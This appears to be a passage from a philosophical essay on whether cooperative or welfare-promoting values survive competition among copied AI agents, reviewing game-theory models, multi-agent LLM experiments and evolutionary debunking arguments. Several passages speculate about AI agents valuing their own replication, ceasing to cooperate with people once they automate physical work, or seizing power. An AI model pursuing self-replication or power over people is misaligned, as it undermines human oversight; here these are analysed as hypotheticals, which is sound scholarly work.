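The odds rule predicts how fast a value spreads once its holders have a copying advantage, but not which values give them that advantage. Hendrycks expects selfish agents to have the advantage, while Boudry and Friederich think it depends on who does the selecting. Game theorists and computer scientists have studied the narrower question of when an agent that helps others ends up with more than an agent that helps only itself.

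### When cooperation pays

The standard model is the prisoner's dilemma. Two agents each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting earns more whatever the other agent does, so two selfish agents both defect and get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

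Suppose that a Reciprocity agent cooperates the first time it meets another agent, and after that does whatever the other did last time. A selfish agent always defects. If each pair meets ten times, the totals are these:

| | Against a Reciprocity agent | Against a selfish agent |
|---|---|---|
| A Reciprocity agent earns | 30 | 9 |
| A selfish agent earns | 14 | 10 |

If half the population is selfish and pairs form at random, Reciprocity agents average 19.5 points and selfish agents average 12. Reciprocity therefore spreads if agents with more points are copied more. But if each pair meets only once, a Reciprocity agent gets 3 points with its own kind and 0 with a selfish agent, for an average of 1.5. A selfish agent gets 5 points with a Reciprocity agent and 1 with another selfish agent, for an average of 3. Reciprocity then declines, although its agents hold the same value as before.

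Repeated dealings help because an agent that defects today loses the other's cooperation tomorrow. This depends on the agents not knowing which meeting will be the last. If they did, they would have nothing to lose by defecting in that meeting, and therefore nothing to lose in the one before it, and so on back to the first.

Even with ten meetings, Reciprocity agents outscore selfish agents only if they make up more than one seventeenth of the population, or about 6%. A lineage that starts at 1% would average 9.2 points against 10.0 for selfish agents, so it would shrink. Choosing partners can prevent this. If one in ten of their partners was another Reciprocity agent, the lineage's agents would average 11.1 points and it would grow.

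Reputation can replace repeated dealings among agents that rarely meet twice, since later partners hear about a defection. Agents can also make verifiable commitments, such as signing a contract under which a defector pays compensation, or delegating their decision to a mediator that cooperates for them only if the other side has delegated too. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts can each sustain mutual cooperation among agents that care only about their own payoffs, as long as further dealings are likely enough for repetition and reputation. The theorem does not guarantee cooperation. If everybody defects, no agent can gain by changing alone, so a population can remain stuck in defection.

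### A simulated prehistory

In *Why Are We Moral?*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025) placed language-model agents in a text-based hunter-gatherer society to see which moral dispositions would last. Every run began with eight agents, two of each of four moral types. Selfish agents cared only about themselves, and kin-focused agents only about their relatives. Reciprocal agents cared about those who would care about them in return, and universal agents cared about everyone, including those who had hurt them. The agents could gather plants, hunt, share food, talk, rob and fight, and children always inherited their parent's type. No agent lived longer than 20 steps, and the researchers counted a type as surviving if any of its members were alive after 80 steps.

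| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful food, types visible | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Less time to talk | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Types hidden | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| All settings | 20 | 12 | 10 | 8 | 4 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that cooperation was the main reason for survival, and that the universal and reciprocal types were the most stable. The universal type did best when agents could not see one another's types, because reciprocal agents sometimes mistook a cooperative agent for a selfish one and refused to work with it. Universal agents avoided such mistakes because they didn't try to sort their partners, and they did nothing to make others suspicious. Selfish agents got little help, and when food was scarce they occasionally attacked one another as rivals.

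Most settings had only four runs, so the difference between three survivals and two is a single run. The definitions also put the selfish type at a disadvantage, because its members had children but did not feed them, and newborns started with only 3 of a possible 40 health points. A Replication agent would be unlikely to neglect its copies, so its closest counterpart is the kin-focused type. That type survived most often when food was plentiful, partly by living off help from universal agents. It also survived most often when the researchers repeated this setting with two other language models.

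The universal agents were not quite Welfare agents either. They were instructed to have as many children as possible and, like every agent, were told that their success would depend on how common their family was at the end. They would also stop working with anyone who exploited them. The simulation therefore tested concern for everyone combined with a strong wish for descendants and some caution about partners.

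A simulation like this can reveal mechanisms that might also operate among AI agents. The downside of being selective about partners is a good candidate, because any agent that chooses partners on poor information will sometimes turn away a good one. But the survival counts are weak evidence of how often AI agents with similar values would be copied. In the simulation, it usually took about four hunters to be fairly sure of killing an animal in one round, so loners went hungry, and children needed food from their parents. AI agents may need partners much less, and a new copy can start work at once. The simulated agents' choices may also reflect the language models' training text about how sharing and betrayal turn out among people. Zhou and colleagues limit their conclusions to simplified social and ecological conditions.

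### Language-model agents under selection

Vallinder and Hughes (2024) ran an early experiment on populations of language-model agents without the prehistoric setting. The agents played a game of giving over ten generations, and the half of each generation that earned more survived and advised the newcomers. Cooperation increased among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not reliably increase with Gemini 1.5, and decreased with GPT-4o. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, point out a weakness that Vallinder and Hughes also acknowledged. A model may tend to make strategies kinder, or less kind, each time it writes a new one, and this tendency could be mistaken for selection.

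Tewolde and colleagues tested six newer and older models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, on the prisoner's dilemma and three similar games. They told each model to maximise its own points. They then simulated 1,000 steps of selection, in which models that earned more took a larger share of the population. The table gives average payoffs, scaled so that 0 is the payoff if all agents defect and 1 is the payoff if all cooperate.

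| Arrangement | Before selection | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated dealings | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Selection eliminated the more cooperative agents, such as those running on GPT-4o, when no arrangement was in place, but it removed most of the remaining defection under any of the three arrangements. Reputation worked much less well, with average payoffs of 0.23 to 0.32, and the researchers could not run the selection step for it. The models even cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record.

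The agents usually cited their own payoffs as at least part of the reason for their choices. When they interacted repeatedly or had reputations, they also often mentioned trust or their influence on what others would do. An agent from the Reciprocity lineage returns help because it thinks it should, but a selfish agent that returns help because doing so raises its own payoff will earn just as much. Competition can therefore lead all agents to return help without making more of them believe that they should.

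Cooperation also depends on how many agents are selfish at the start and how often agents make mistakes. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) asked four recent models to write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs as above. In simulated populations of 12, more successful attitudes replaced less successful ones until only one was left. When the three attitudes started out equally common, aggression took over in 2% to 27% of runs, depending on the model and the prompt, compared with the 33% expected by chance.

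Cooperation lost most of its advantage when eight of the 12 agents started out aggressive and one action in ten flipped at random. Aggression took over in 52% to 77% of runs, compared with the 67% expected by chance, so it had little advantage either. Random flips hurt agents that reciprocate, because one accidental defection can start a series of retaliations between two agents that would otherwise have cooperated.

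Cooperation fares worse in large, anonymous groups. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated 512 users whose AI assistants played games about shared resources. A model wrote each assistant's strategy, either for a selfish user or for a public-spirited one described with words such as "altruistic" and "benevolent". Over 2,000 generations, users tended to copy the set-ups of higher earners. In groups of four, between 18% and 56% of users ended up with a public-spirited assistant, depending on the game. In groups of 64, only 9% to 19% did, and total welfare fell to between 4% and 23% of the way from the worst possible outcome to the best.

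One of the three games shows why group size matters. Each player can put one unit into a common pot, which is doubled and divided equally. A contributor gets back half of its unit in a group of four, but only about 3% in a group of 64. Small groups also sometimes consist entirely of cooperative players by chance, and these groups do very well. Players in these games could see only how many others had cooperated, so they could not punish or avoid a particular free-rider. Willis and colleagues have in mind assistants that share an online service with limited capacity, where each can take more than its share without being identified.

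### Commitments that others can see

If agents could see what others were bound to do, they might avoid some of these problems. Ao and Wu (2026), in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, describe a mathematical model in which such visibility helps at first and then backfires. In their model, people use AIs to act for them, and the people's preferences evolve. Some people are selfish, while others are conditional cooperators, who like mutual cooperation for its own sake but defect if they expect the other side to defect.

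Ao and Wu illustrate the model with the payoffs used above, and add 3 points of satisfaction for a conditional cooperator whenever both sides cooperate. Each pair meets only once, and nobody can see anyone else's preferences. Without AI, conditional cooperators all defect if they make up less than half the population, because each thinks the other side will probably defect. With AI, people act through either a "moral AI" that can only cooperate or an ordinary AI that can do either, and each side sees which kind the other has chosen. If conditional cooperators make up more than one sixth of the population, some of them will choose the moral AI, because seeing it persuades other conditional cooperators to cooperate.

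Selfish people can also see who uses the moral AI, and they take advantage. If 40% of the population are conditional cooperators, 70% of them use the moral AI. Not counting the extra satisfaction, conditional cooperators then earn an average of 1.31 points and selfish people 2.12. If people who earn more become more common, conditional cooperators decline to one sixth of the population, at which point nobody uses the moral AI any more. When opponents see the choice of AI only most of the time, the decline stops somewhat earlier, because the commitment is worth less to the people who make it.

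A right to refuse partners can stop the decline. In one equilibrium, everyone uses the moral AI and refuses to deal with anyone who doesn't, so everyone earns 3 points and selection favours neither type. Other equilibria still favour selfish people, and in none do conditional cooperators earn more than they do, so at best selfish people behave as well as everyone else without becoming less common.

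Ao and Wu do not apply this to lineages of AI agents, but the same logic would hold for agents that use their earnings to copy themselves. A Welfare agent that visibly cooperates with everybody is like someone using the moral AI. A Reciprocity agent offers less, since it cooperates only with those who cooperate. If other agents can read its program, it can make this condition credible even in a single meeting. Ao and Wu cite work by Moshe Tennenholtz showing that programs can sustain cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma played only once if they can inspect each other.

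*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) tested how cooperation fares under simulated selection, using agents built on the language model Kimi-K2 that played by submitting programs their opponents could read. Cooperative agents did well in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where cooperation needs only a simple program that reciprocates. In the Coin Game, which requires reasoning about space and time, agents that maximised their own payoffs took over. Being able to read an opponent's program may not help agents cooperate much if none of them can write a good cooperative program.

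### Would very advanced AIs become cooperative?

The experiments involve present-day models and simple games. Vallstrom (2026) argues more generally, in *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, that AIs subject to evolution will face the same pressure to cooperate as living things do. For example, suppose two of four equally skilled foragers find plenty of food one day by luck, and the other two find none. One lucky forager shares with an unlucky one, who survives. The other lucky forager keeps everything, and the fourth starves. When the two lucky foragers later find nothing, the one who shared gets food from the forager she saved, and the one who didn't share dies.

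Someone who already had plenty of food lost little by sharing it, because extra food is worth less the more one has. Vallstrom thinks many resources have such diminishing returns, so wealthier agents should find cooperation easier. Very advanced AIs would then be cooperative and have little reason to occupy whole galaxies, which could explain why we see no sign of such AIs.

Whether cooperative and welfare-promoting values survive competition depends on what the AIs want. A forager can use only so much food, but a Replication agent values its thousandth copy as much as its first, so it will never have computing power to spare. The foragers' story also depends on repayment, since the generous forager lives only because the one she saved was able to return the favour. The lack of visible signs of advanced AIs in space is evidence about their values only if such AIs already exist somewhere,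 which Vallstrom has to assume.

In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) argues from convergent evolution, in which unrelated species develop similar traits because they face similar problems, as sharks and dolphins both developed streamlined bodies. Similarly, any social species is likely to develop a rule against killing members of its own group, because groups without one tend to die out. AIs might inherit such norms from human writing or work them out for themselves, and Sekatskaya thinks they could keep these norms as long as they live in a society where cooperation benefits everyone involved. It is a separate question whether convergence on these norms would be evidence that they are true.

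That condition may not last. Sekatskaya argues for peace between AIs and people partly on the grounds that AIs need human power grids, chip factories and supply chains, but also allows that an advanced AI might eventually automate all physical work. AIs would then still affect people, but might gain little from cooperating with them.

Sekatskaya also considers the objection that an AI, unlike a person, could delete its moral sense, and replies with a thought experiment about a "Psychopathy Pill" that would make people stop caring about babies. People who care about babies would refuse the pill, even for a reward, and an AI that identified with its values would likewise refuse to delete them. This is a good explanation of why a single agent might keep its values, but a population could still lose them. If one successor in a thousand loses its concern for others, through a copying error or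 a bad decision, and leaves more copies as a result, its descendants can eventually outnumber the rest.

The other agents would have to copy their values almost perfectly or stop any agents whose values had changed. Sekatskaya expects AIs to police one another, because an agent that tried to seize power would threaten them all. They would have less reason to stop an agent that harmed only beings they had no use for.

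### Those who can repay and those who cannot

Nearly all of this evidence concerns help that may be returned. It supports the claim that Reciprocity, or at least the behaviour it recommends, can survive among agents that meet repeatedly, can choose their partners or can check one another's commitments. It gives much less support to the same claim about Welfare, whose agents also care about beings that will never be able to help them.

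Suppose the ten-meeting game has a third group, Welfare agents, who always cooperate. If each group makes up a third of the population, selfish agents average 24.7 points, Reciprocity agents 23 and Welfare agents 20. Selfish agents scored far below Reciprocity agents when those were the only two groups, but now they come first because each one scores 50 points against every Welfare agent it plays.

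A sensible Welfare agent would not play like this. Feeding exploiters leaves less for everyone else, so an agent that cared about everyone's well-being would have good reason to stop. It could return like for like, as Reciprocity agents do, and earn just as much. But this only works with other players, and many of the beings that Welfare agents care about are not players. A hen cannot return a favour or refuse to deal with someone who treats her badly, however often they meet. An agent gets nothing back for what it gives her, and in Lo and Zhao's calculation a 5% loss was enough to make unrewarded service rare.

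None of the experiments tests this kind of concern. The simulated prehistory seems to come closest, since its universal agents cared about all the other agents, but nearly all of those could hunt, share food or become allies. Universal agents could still hunt animals for food, like any other agent. Vallstrom doesn't expect concern for all to evolve either. On Vallstrom's account, advanced AIs would probably help when another advanced AI or an old civilisation asked and helping required little of them, but they would not go around the universe relieving suffering.

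Concern for those who cannot repay might still survive as a by-product of selection for something else. Pilgrim and colleagues show how this could happen and how it could go wrong. They ran markets of 20 agents that solved arithmetic problems and differed only in their written instructions. New agents, given altered copies of successful agents' instructions, replaced those that went bankrupt. Where the market fined wrong answers, accuracy rose from 37% to 94% over 25 rounds. Where it charged for the length of an agent's output and ignored mistakes, accuracy fell to 10%, although the rules did not reward mistakes. Agents that wrote less also calculated worse, so selection for short output reduced accuracy too. Accuracy did not fall in a third version without selection, so the way the model rewrote the instructions did not cause the collapse.

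Most markets don't select agents for how they feel about hens. Concern for animals could still spread if the most skilled agents happen to have it, as with the Welfare value of the best code-writing model. But if caring makes agents slower or more expensive, it could disappear without anyone wanting it to, as accuracy did.

The domestication that Boudry and Friederich describe is a more dependable way for welfare-promoting values to survive competition. If customers refuse to use agents that are indifferent to animals, then animals such as hens can benefit without giving anything in return. But this works only while people still decide which agents to copy.

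## Do the debunking arguments apply to values that spread by copying?

Competition can make a value common among AI agents whether or not the value is correct. Street and Joyce describe a similar situation among humans, but their arguments also rely on genes, distant ancestors and human weakness of will, which may have no counterpart in software. They and the other philosophers in this debate wrote about people, so every claim here about the three lineages extends their arguments. The extension assumes that the agents have beliefs about what is good or right. If a Reciprocity agent only behaves as if it had such a belief, it has no belief for a debunking argument to undermine.

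### Street's premises

Street's first premise is that natural selection shaped human judgements indirectly, through wordless tendencies, so critics can attack two steps. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* argues that most of the content of moral norms comes from culture, not biology. Attitudes to slavery, women's place in society and gay people have changed within centuries or even decades, far too fast for genetic change to explain.

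A firm that copies an AI agent's weights and stored memories also copies its judgements, such as "one ought to help those who help you", along with whatever the agent would say in their defence. Selection can therefore act directly on whole judgements. Rapid change in agents' values would not rule out selection as the explanation, since a value could spread through a population of agents within days.

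Developers could also have better evidence of how values spread among AI agents than we have for humans. Street calls her evolutionary claims speculative and makes her argument conditional on their being roughly right. Much of her evidence comes from the judgements people make today, such as the widespread belief that kindness deserves kindness. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* raises the suspicion that she picked convenient examples. Many people believe that racism is deplorable, that one should avoid eating meat or that the interests of future generations matter, and it is hard to see how these beliefs help anyone to have more descendants. Few people believe that they may kill their stepchildren, although that belief might well help them spread their genes. Developers who kept logs of which agents they copied and why could look up how Reciprocity spread instead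 of inferring it from such patterns.

The logs might also create a problem for the debunker if they showed that Welfare agents multiplied only because they happened to run on the model that wrote the best code. Koon notes that selection favours a trait for those of its effects that increase reproduction, and in that case the Welfare value had no such effect. The debunker can reply, as Kahane did about genetic drift, that if a value spread for reasons unrelated to its content, its success is no evidence that it is true.

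A bigger obstacle for the debunker is that AI agents get their values from people before copying spreads them. A language model learns from human writing, and its developers then train it towards the values they want. Reciprocity agents may believe that one should return help because people have been writing so for thousands of years. Welfare agents may care about every sentient being because somebody at a company thought about animals and decided that the agents should. In Street's analogy of a boat adrift on the way to Bermuda, these agents start from wherever human thought has already reached, so if people are close to the evaluative truth, the agents may be as well.

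This helps only if human values are trustworthy, and Street argues that a realist cannot trust them. Reciprocity is one of her examples of a judgement that selection encouraged, so an agent that learned it from books has indirectly inherited the influence of natural selection, even if nobody ever copies the agent. Valuing welfare may have a more trustworthy origin, since concern for those who can't return the favour is among the beliefs hardest to explain by selection. If many agents came to value replication, copying would probably be the main reason, because people have written plenty about wanting children but little in praise of exact duplicates, and few developers would train an agent to value them.

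Kahane replies to Street that people could use any values that selection did not shape to check the rest. This reply may work better for AI agents than for people. Copying an agent copies all its values, so they become common together, but only a few of them will have affected how often it was copied. If an agent could identify those few, it could use its other values to examine them.

Developers may also be able to question an AI agent's ancestors, which no one can do with Stone Age humans. They could restart an archived agent from the first round and compare its judgements with those of a descendant from round 189. The comparison would show what had changed but not which agent was right, and the archived agent's values would still have come from people.

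### Joyce's premises

Joyce's causal premise is that people evolved a belief in moral requirements because the desire to help is unreliable on its own. AI agents may not need such a belief to cooperate. An agent that has worked out that it benefits from returning help can keep doing so without getting tired. Tewolde and colleagues' models often cooperated even though their instructions were to maximise their own points.

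*Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* raises a related doubt about humans. Temptation also keeps people from storing food for the winter. If temptation explains why people evolved a belief in moral requirements, it should equally explain beliefs about what is prudent, or about what falling temperatures give us reason to expect. The debunking argument would then apply to those beliefs too. Joyce can't accept that, because his argument relies on scientific evidence and he recommends keeping moral talk on grounds of prudence.

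Today's AI agents almost certainly acquired moral concepts from human language, rather than because agents with such concepts left more copies. Joyce's premise therefore applies to them only indirectly. This could change if agents that described themselves as bound to return help found partners more easily. Competition might then come to favour moral thinking for much the same reason that Joyce thinks natural selection did.

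Another gap in the human case is that, according to the same paper, biological models of altruism explain only behaviour, not beliefs or motives. Copying partly closes this gap, because anyone who copies the behaviour by copying the weights also copies the belief that produced it. But this explains only why the belief and the behaviour stay together, not how they first became linked.

Joyce's other premise, that moral judgements would have helped our ancestors even if they had not been true, applies easily to AI agents. The payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma are the same whether or not agents really ought to return help. The premise fits the value of replication best, because agents that value replication make copies of themselves, which spreads the value whether or not the copies are good.

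Koon asks for an independent check on the moral sense, and AI agents would also struggle to find one. They could consult people, but Koon doubts the human moral sense. They could consult other lineages, but those have survived the same competition.

### Does selection explain why an agent holds a value?

All these premises assume that selection can explain an agent's beliefs. Suppose a firm deletes every agent that fails to return help. The deletions explain why all the firm's agents return help, but they don't seem to explain why any particular one does, since the agents that remain were returning help already. *The Nature of Selection* (1984), by the philosopher of biology Elliott Sober, draws this conclusion about natural selection in general. On Sober's view, selection may explain why a population consists of long-necked giraffes rather than other, short-necked ones, but it cannot explain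 why a given giraffe has a long neck rather than a short one. If he is right, the debunker seems to have explained the wrong thing, because the question is whether a particular agent's belief is justified.

*The Negative View of Natural Selection* (Birch 2012) sets out a later version of Sober's argument. It concerns organisms with only one parent, so it suits copied agents well. Suppose a Reciprocity agent leaves two copies while a selfish agent leaves none. Selection explains this difference in numbers. If selection had worked differently, the Reciprocity agent might have left no copies, and neither copy would exist. Or it might have left more, and both would exist and believe in returning help, as they do now. In neither case would either copy have been selfish. Sober gives the analogy of a diner whose sweet tooth explains why he ordered dessert but not why he is looking at cake instead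 of ice cream.

Karen Neander objected that selection does more than eliminate variants. Complex traits usually need several changes, and selection multiplies the creatures that have the early changes, which makes a later change more likely to occur in some of them. Suppose that agents can come to hold Replication in two steps. An agent first comes to value its own survival, and later a random change extends this concern to its copies. Suppose also that each agent that has taken the first step has a one in 1,000 chance of taking the second in each round. With ten such agents, the chance that at least one takes the second step in a given round is about 1%. Once selection has multiplied them to 1,000, the chance is 63%. In that case, selection helps to explain why Replication exists at all, as well as why it is common.

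Sober could accept this arithmetic, since his view allows that selection explains how new traits arise in a population. He denies that it explains why one individual has a trait that the same individual might have lacked. Birch therefore attacks Sober's test of explanation, under which selection explains an agent's value only if different selection would have given that same agent a different value.

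Birch's counterexample to Sober's test is a dark moth with dark parents. Suppose that no pale moth survives long enough to breed. If the parents had been pale, this moth would never have existed, so it is false that it would have been pale. Sober's test therefore implies that the parents' genes do not help to explain the moth's colour, which is absurd. Birch prefers to start from the most plausible story in which the individual ends up with the other trait and ask what would have had to happen differently, which can include selection.

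Helgeson (2015), in *There Is No Asymmetry of Identity Assumptions in the Debate over Selection*, replies that anyone who imagines an individual in a different history has to say what makes it the same individual. Suppose Helgeson took the subway to work and arrived at nine, but would have arrived at half past nine on foot. The imagined walker is clearly Helgeson, because the two histories are identical up to that morning. Now suppose someone says that Helgeson arrived at nine because Helgeson did not die in the night, and that otherwise a colleague called Charlotte would have arrived at half past. That explanation fails because Charlotte is someone else. If two imagined histories diverge before an organism exists, the organism has no past common to both that could settle whether it is the same individual.

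AI agents need not have generations of this kind. A firm could keep 100 agents running for years and every month overwrite the values of the ten lowest earners with those of the ten highest. A selfish agent could come to believe in returning help this way. It would keep its memories and projects, so by Helgeson's standard of continuity it would be the same agent, and if selfish agents had earned more it would have stayed selfish. Selection would therefore explain its value even by Sober's strict test. Cheng, in *Organismic Traits and the Explanatory Scope of Natural Selection*, finds similar exceptions in biology. One is horizontal gene transfer, in which an organism acquires genes from a source other than its parents.

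Philosophers have not settled the dispute over what selection explains, which McLoone (2022), in *Natural Selection's Explanatory Scope*, counts among the field's ongoing debates. Witteveen (2021), in *Evolutionary debunking arguments and the explanatory scope of natural selection*, argues that the charge that debunkers misunderstand what selection explains is based on a mistake. But the debunker doesn't have to win this dispute. Even if Sober is right about copied agents, each holds its value because its parent did, and so on back to the first agent in the lineage that held it. Whether the value is justified then depends on how that first agent came to hold it, so it is not enough for the debunker to show that the value's holders left more copies.

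### Proximate and ultimate causes

Mogensen (2014) explains in *Evolutionary debunking arguments in ethics* that biologists distinguish a trait's proximate causes, which operate within an organism's lifetime, from its ultimate causes, which belong to its evolutionary history. Identifying one kind of cause doesn't rule out the other. Similarly, the First World War broke out both because someone assassinated Archduke Franz Ferdinand and because alliances tied the great powers together.

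*The Debunking Challenge to Realism* (Levy and Levy, 2016) discusses a later paper in which Mogensen accuses debunkers of confusing ultimate and proximate causes. Even if natural selection favoured moral beliefs for reasons unrelated to their truth, people today might still form their moral beliefs by recognising moral truths, through reasoning or intuition. The same goes for AI agents. The ultimate cause of an agent's belief in Reciprocity may be that agents which returned help left more copies for 189 rounds. The proximate cause may be a conclusion stored in its memory or an argument it works through each time the question comes up, and the copying history is compatible with either.

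Levy and Levy reply that ultimate causes are still evidence about proximate ones. Swainson's thrush breeds in the colder parts of North America and winters in Central and South America. If it began to migrate when the climates of these regions differed much less than they do now, it is unlikely to have a fixed programme for flying south and more likely to follow differences in climate. Similarly, if the pressures on our ancestors did not depend on moral truth, our ancestors probably had no ability to detect it, and we probably inherited none.

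This makes the debunker's conclusion only probable, and Levy and Levy think its strength depends on how flexible the inherited trait is. A fruit fly's eye evolved by natural selection, yet it has about 1,100 light-receptor cells if the fly develops at 15 degrees and only 750 at 30 degrees. Moral beliefs might also respond to their surroundings, and in the right surroundings people might revise them towards the truth.

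The inference from ancestor to descendant is safer for AI agents, because copies can be almost exact. But developers can also investigate the proximate causes of an agent's belief by experiment. They could remove the stored conclusion from one copy of the agent and ask it the question again, or they could refute the agent's argument. If the agent then drops the belief, the belief probably depended at least partly on the argument. If it finds another argument every time, the belief probably came before the reasons.

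Debunking arguments usually appeal to the claim that natural selection favors moral beliefs whether or not they are true. Mogensen doubts that this appeal can succeed, and defends a different debunking argument. Whales have horizontal tails, while fish have vertical ones, because whales descend from land mammals that ran by flexing their spines up and down. Horizontal tails aren't better for life in the sea. Mogensen suggests that human moral outlooks may reflect similar accidents of ancestry, and connects the doubt this raises to the question of how to respond when others disagree.

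An AI population could easily contain such accidents. Suppose two values, Reciprocity and helping whoever is in greatest need, would have spread equally well. Reciprocity became common because the first successful model happened to hold it and other firms built on that model. If a rival had released its model a week earlier, equally capable agents would have found the other value just as obvious. An agent that learns this has some reason to doubt its intuition, even though selection favoured neither value over the other.

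### One value, two origins

The importance of origins is clearest when two lineages hold the same value. Suppose the founder of one lineage arrives at Reciprocity by a good argument. It notices that an agent that takes help and refuses to return it claims an exemption it would not grant to others. The founder looks for a justification for the exemption, finds none, and concludes that one should return help. A copying error changes a few weights in the founder of another lineage, which from then on finds it obvious that one should return help. Call these the reasoned and the accidental lineage. They return help equally reliably, so other agents treat them alike and they leave copies at the same rate.

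The accidental founder is no longer justified in its belief once it learns its history, because the error would have produced that belief whether or not it was true, as with Joyce's pill. The reasoned founder is justified because it has an argument, which a critic has to answer, as with Marx's theory of alienation. Both conclusions would hold even if nobody had ever copied either founder.

Their descendants inherit this difference. A later member of the reasoned lineage that still has the argument and can follow it is in the same position as the founder. If it has kept only the conclusion and a reliable record that an ancestor argued for it, it resembles a mathematician who remembers proving a theorem but has forgotten the proof. Its belief can still be reasonable, though it is easier to undermine. A descendant of the accidental lineage has no better justification than its founder had. Its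 ancestors prospered for 189 rounds, but they would have prospered equally if the belief had been false. It can remedy this simply by considering the other lineage's argument and accepting Reciprocity on that basis.

As a debunker may point out, copying spreads values whether the arguments behind them are good or bad. If the founder that reasoned its way to its conclusion had reached it by a blunder instead, its lineage would have grown just as fast. The lineage's success is therefore not evidence for or against the argument. An agent that has access to the argument can still judge it on its merits.

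An agent that has lost its records is worse off. Suppose that a quarter of all Reciprocity agents descend from founders with good arguments and the rest from founders that came to the belief by accident. If both groups leave copies at the same rate, an agent that doesn't know its ancestry should estimate a 25% chance that its belief began with a good argument. Now suppose that the accidental lineages leave 5% more copies per round, perhaps because they spend no computing time on reasoning. After 50 rounds, the chance is less than 3%. The belief itself hasn't changed, but selection has made holding it much weaker evidence that it began with a good argument.

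Selection can also threaten the reasoned lineage more seriously, by changing which arguments its members find convincing. Suppose that agents have slightly different standards, and that those which readily accept arguments for returning help attract more partners and leave more copies. After many rounds, nearly every agent will find such arguments convincing. Suppose also that half of the arguments an agent meets are good, and that at the start it accepts 80% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. The odds that an argument it accepts is good are then 4 to 1. If selection produces agents that accept 95% of all arguments for returning help, good or bad, the odds for those arguments fall to 1 to 1, and an agent's finding one convincing is no evidence that it is sound.

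If this selection happened before the founder of the reasoned lineage considered its argument, the doubt applies to the founder too. If it happened afterwards, the founder reasoned with unaffected standards, and the doubt applies only to descendants that rely on their own assessment of the argument. Those descendants could consult an archived copy of the founder, or take a test in which a developer gives them arguments with deliberate logical errors, half in favour of returning help and half against. If they missed more errors in the arguments in favour, their standards would be biased towards returning help. The developer can run this test without knowing whether one should return help.

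But the logic test covers only the steps of an argument, and every moral argument also needs a moral starting point. The founder's starting point was that claiming an exemption for oneself requires a justification, which no logic test could confirm. If agents find this obvious only because those that found it obvious cooperated more, the doubt about Reciprocity applies to the starting point too. As Street argues about reflection, people can judge some of their values only by relying on other values. So the reasoned lineage keeps its justification as long as selection has not also shaped the standards and starting points on which its argument depends. Whether competition could also favour agents that are good at recognising moral truths is a separate question.

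### Agreement among copies

An agent might try to answer these doubts by pointing out that almost everyone agrees with it. Among people, wide agreement is often good evidence. Suppose that a claim is as likely to be true as false, and that ten judges consider it separately, each with a 60% chance of being right. Every judge who accepts the claim multiplies the odds in its favour by 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 1.5. If all ten accept it, the odds are

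1.5^10 ≈ 58 to 1.

If the ten judges are exact copies with the same information, the other nine verdicts are bound to match the first. The odds are therefore 1.5 to 1, the same as with a single judge, however many copies there are.

Real agents are often neither independent nor identical. Different firms train their models on much of the same writing, and agents from the same model may have had different experiences. Suppose there is some chance that all ten verdicts simply repeat a shared source, itself right 60% of the time, and that otherwise the ten judges are independent. The odds after a unanimous verdict in favour of the claim are these:

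| Chance of a shared source | Odds that the claim is true |
|---|---|
| None | 58 to 1 |
| 0.1% | 13 to 1 |
| 1% | 2.9 to 1 |
| 10% | 1.6 to 1 |
| 100% | 1.5 to 1 |

Even a 1% chance of a shared source removes most of the agreement's value as evidence. Ten independent judges who are each right 60% of the time will all get a true claim right only about 0.6% of the time, so when all ten agree, a shared source becomes a likely explanation.

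The weight of agreement on a value therefore depends on how many times agents reached the value separately, and by what means. If 9,900 of 10,000 agents hold Reciprocity, and all of them descend from one founder that reasoned its way to the value and another that acquired it through a copying error, their agreement counts as one independent judgment. The second founder adds no evidence because a copying error is as likely to produce a false belief as a true one.

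Sekatskaya's suggestion that AIs might converge on cooperative norms raises a similar problem. Suppose that 20 lineages with no common ancestor all come to believe Reciprocity because agents that return help outcompete those that don't. They would have come to believe it whether or not it was true, so their agreement is no evidence for it. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* compares the rule against harming others indiscriminately to covering one's head in the sun. Both may be solutions that intelligent beings everywhere would find. Such convergence is good evidence that a rule is useful. It would be evidence that the rule is true only if the lineages had weighed the reasons independently, using standards that competition had not pushed in the same direction.

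### Which values does the argument reach?

Like the original, the extended argument assumes moral realism. It also applies only to agents that know or suspect how their values arose. If both conditions hold, its strength depends more on a value's origin than on how many copies its holders left.

The value most vulnerable to debunking is replication itself. If it arose by random changes and spread because agents who held it copied themselves, then copying explains why it is common and, where the changes built on one another, some of its content. Those agents would need a separate argument that more copies of themselves are good, and they would need to find it convincing for some reason other than that believing it leads to more copies.

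The debunking arguments undermine an agent's belief in reciprocity in some cases. An agent that values reciprocity because of a copying error has no justification for doing so. An agent that learned the value from human writing has as much justification as the people who wrote it, so a realist who accepts Street's argument about people must also accept it about the agent. An agent that has a good argument for reciprocity keeps its justification, unless selection also favoured the standards that make the argument seem good.

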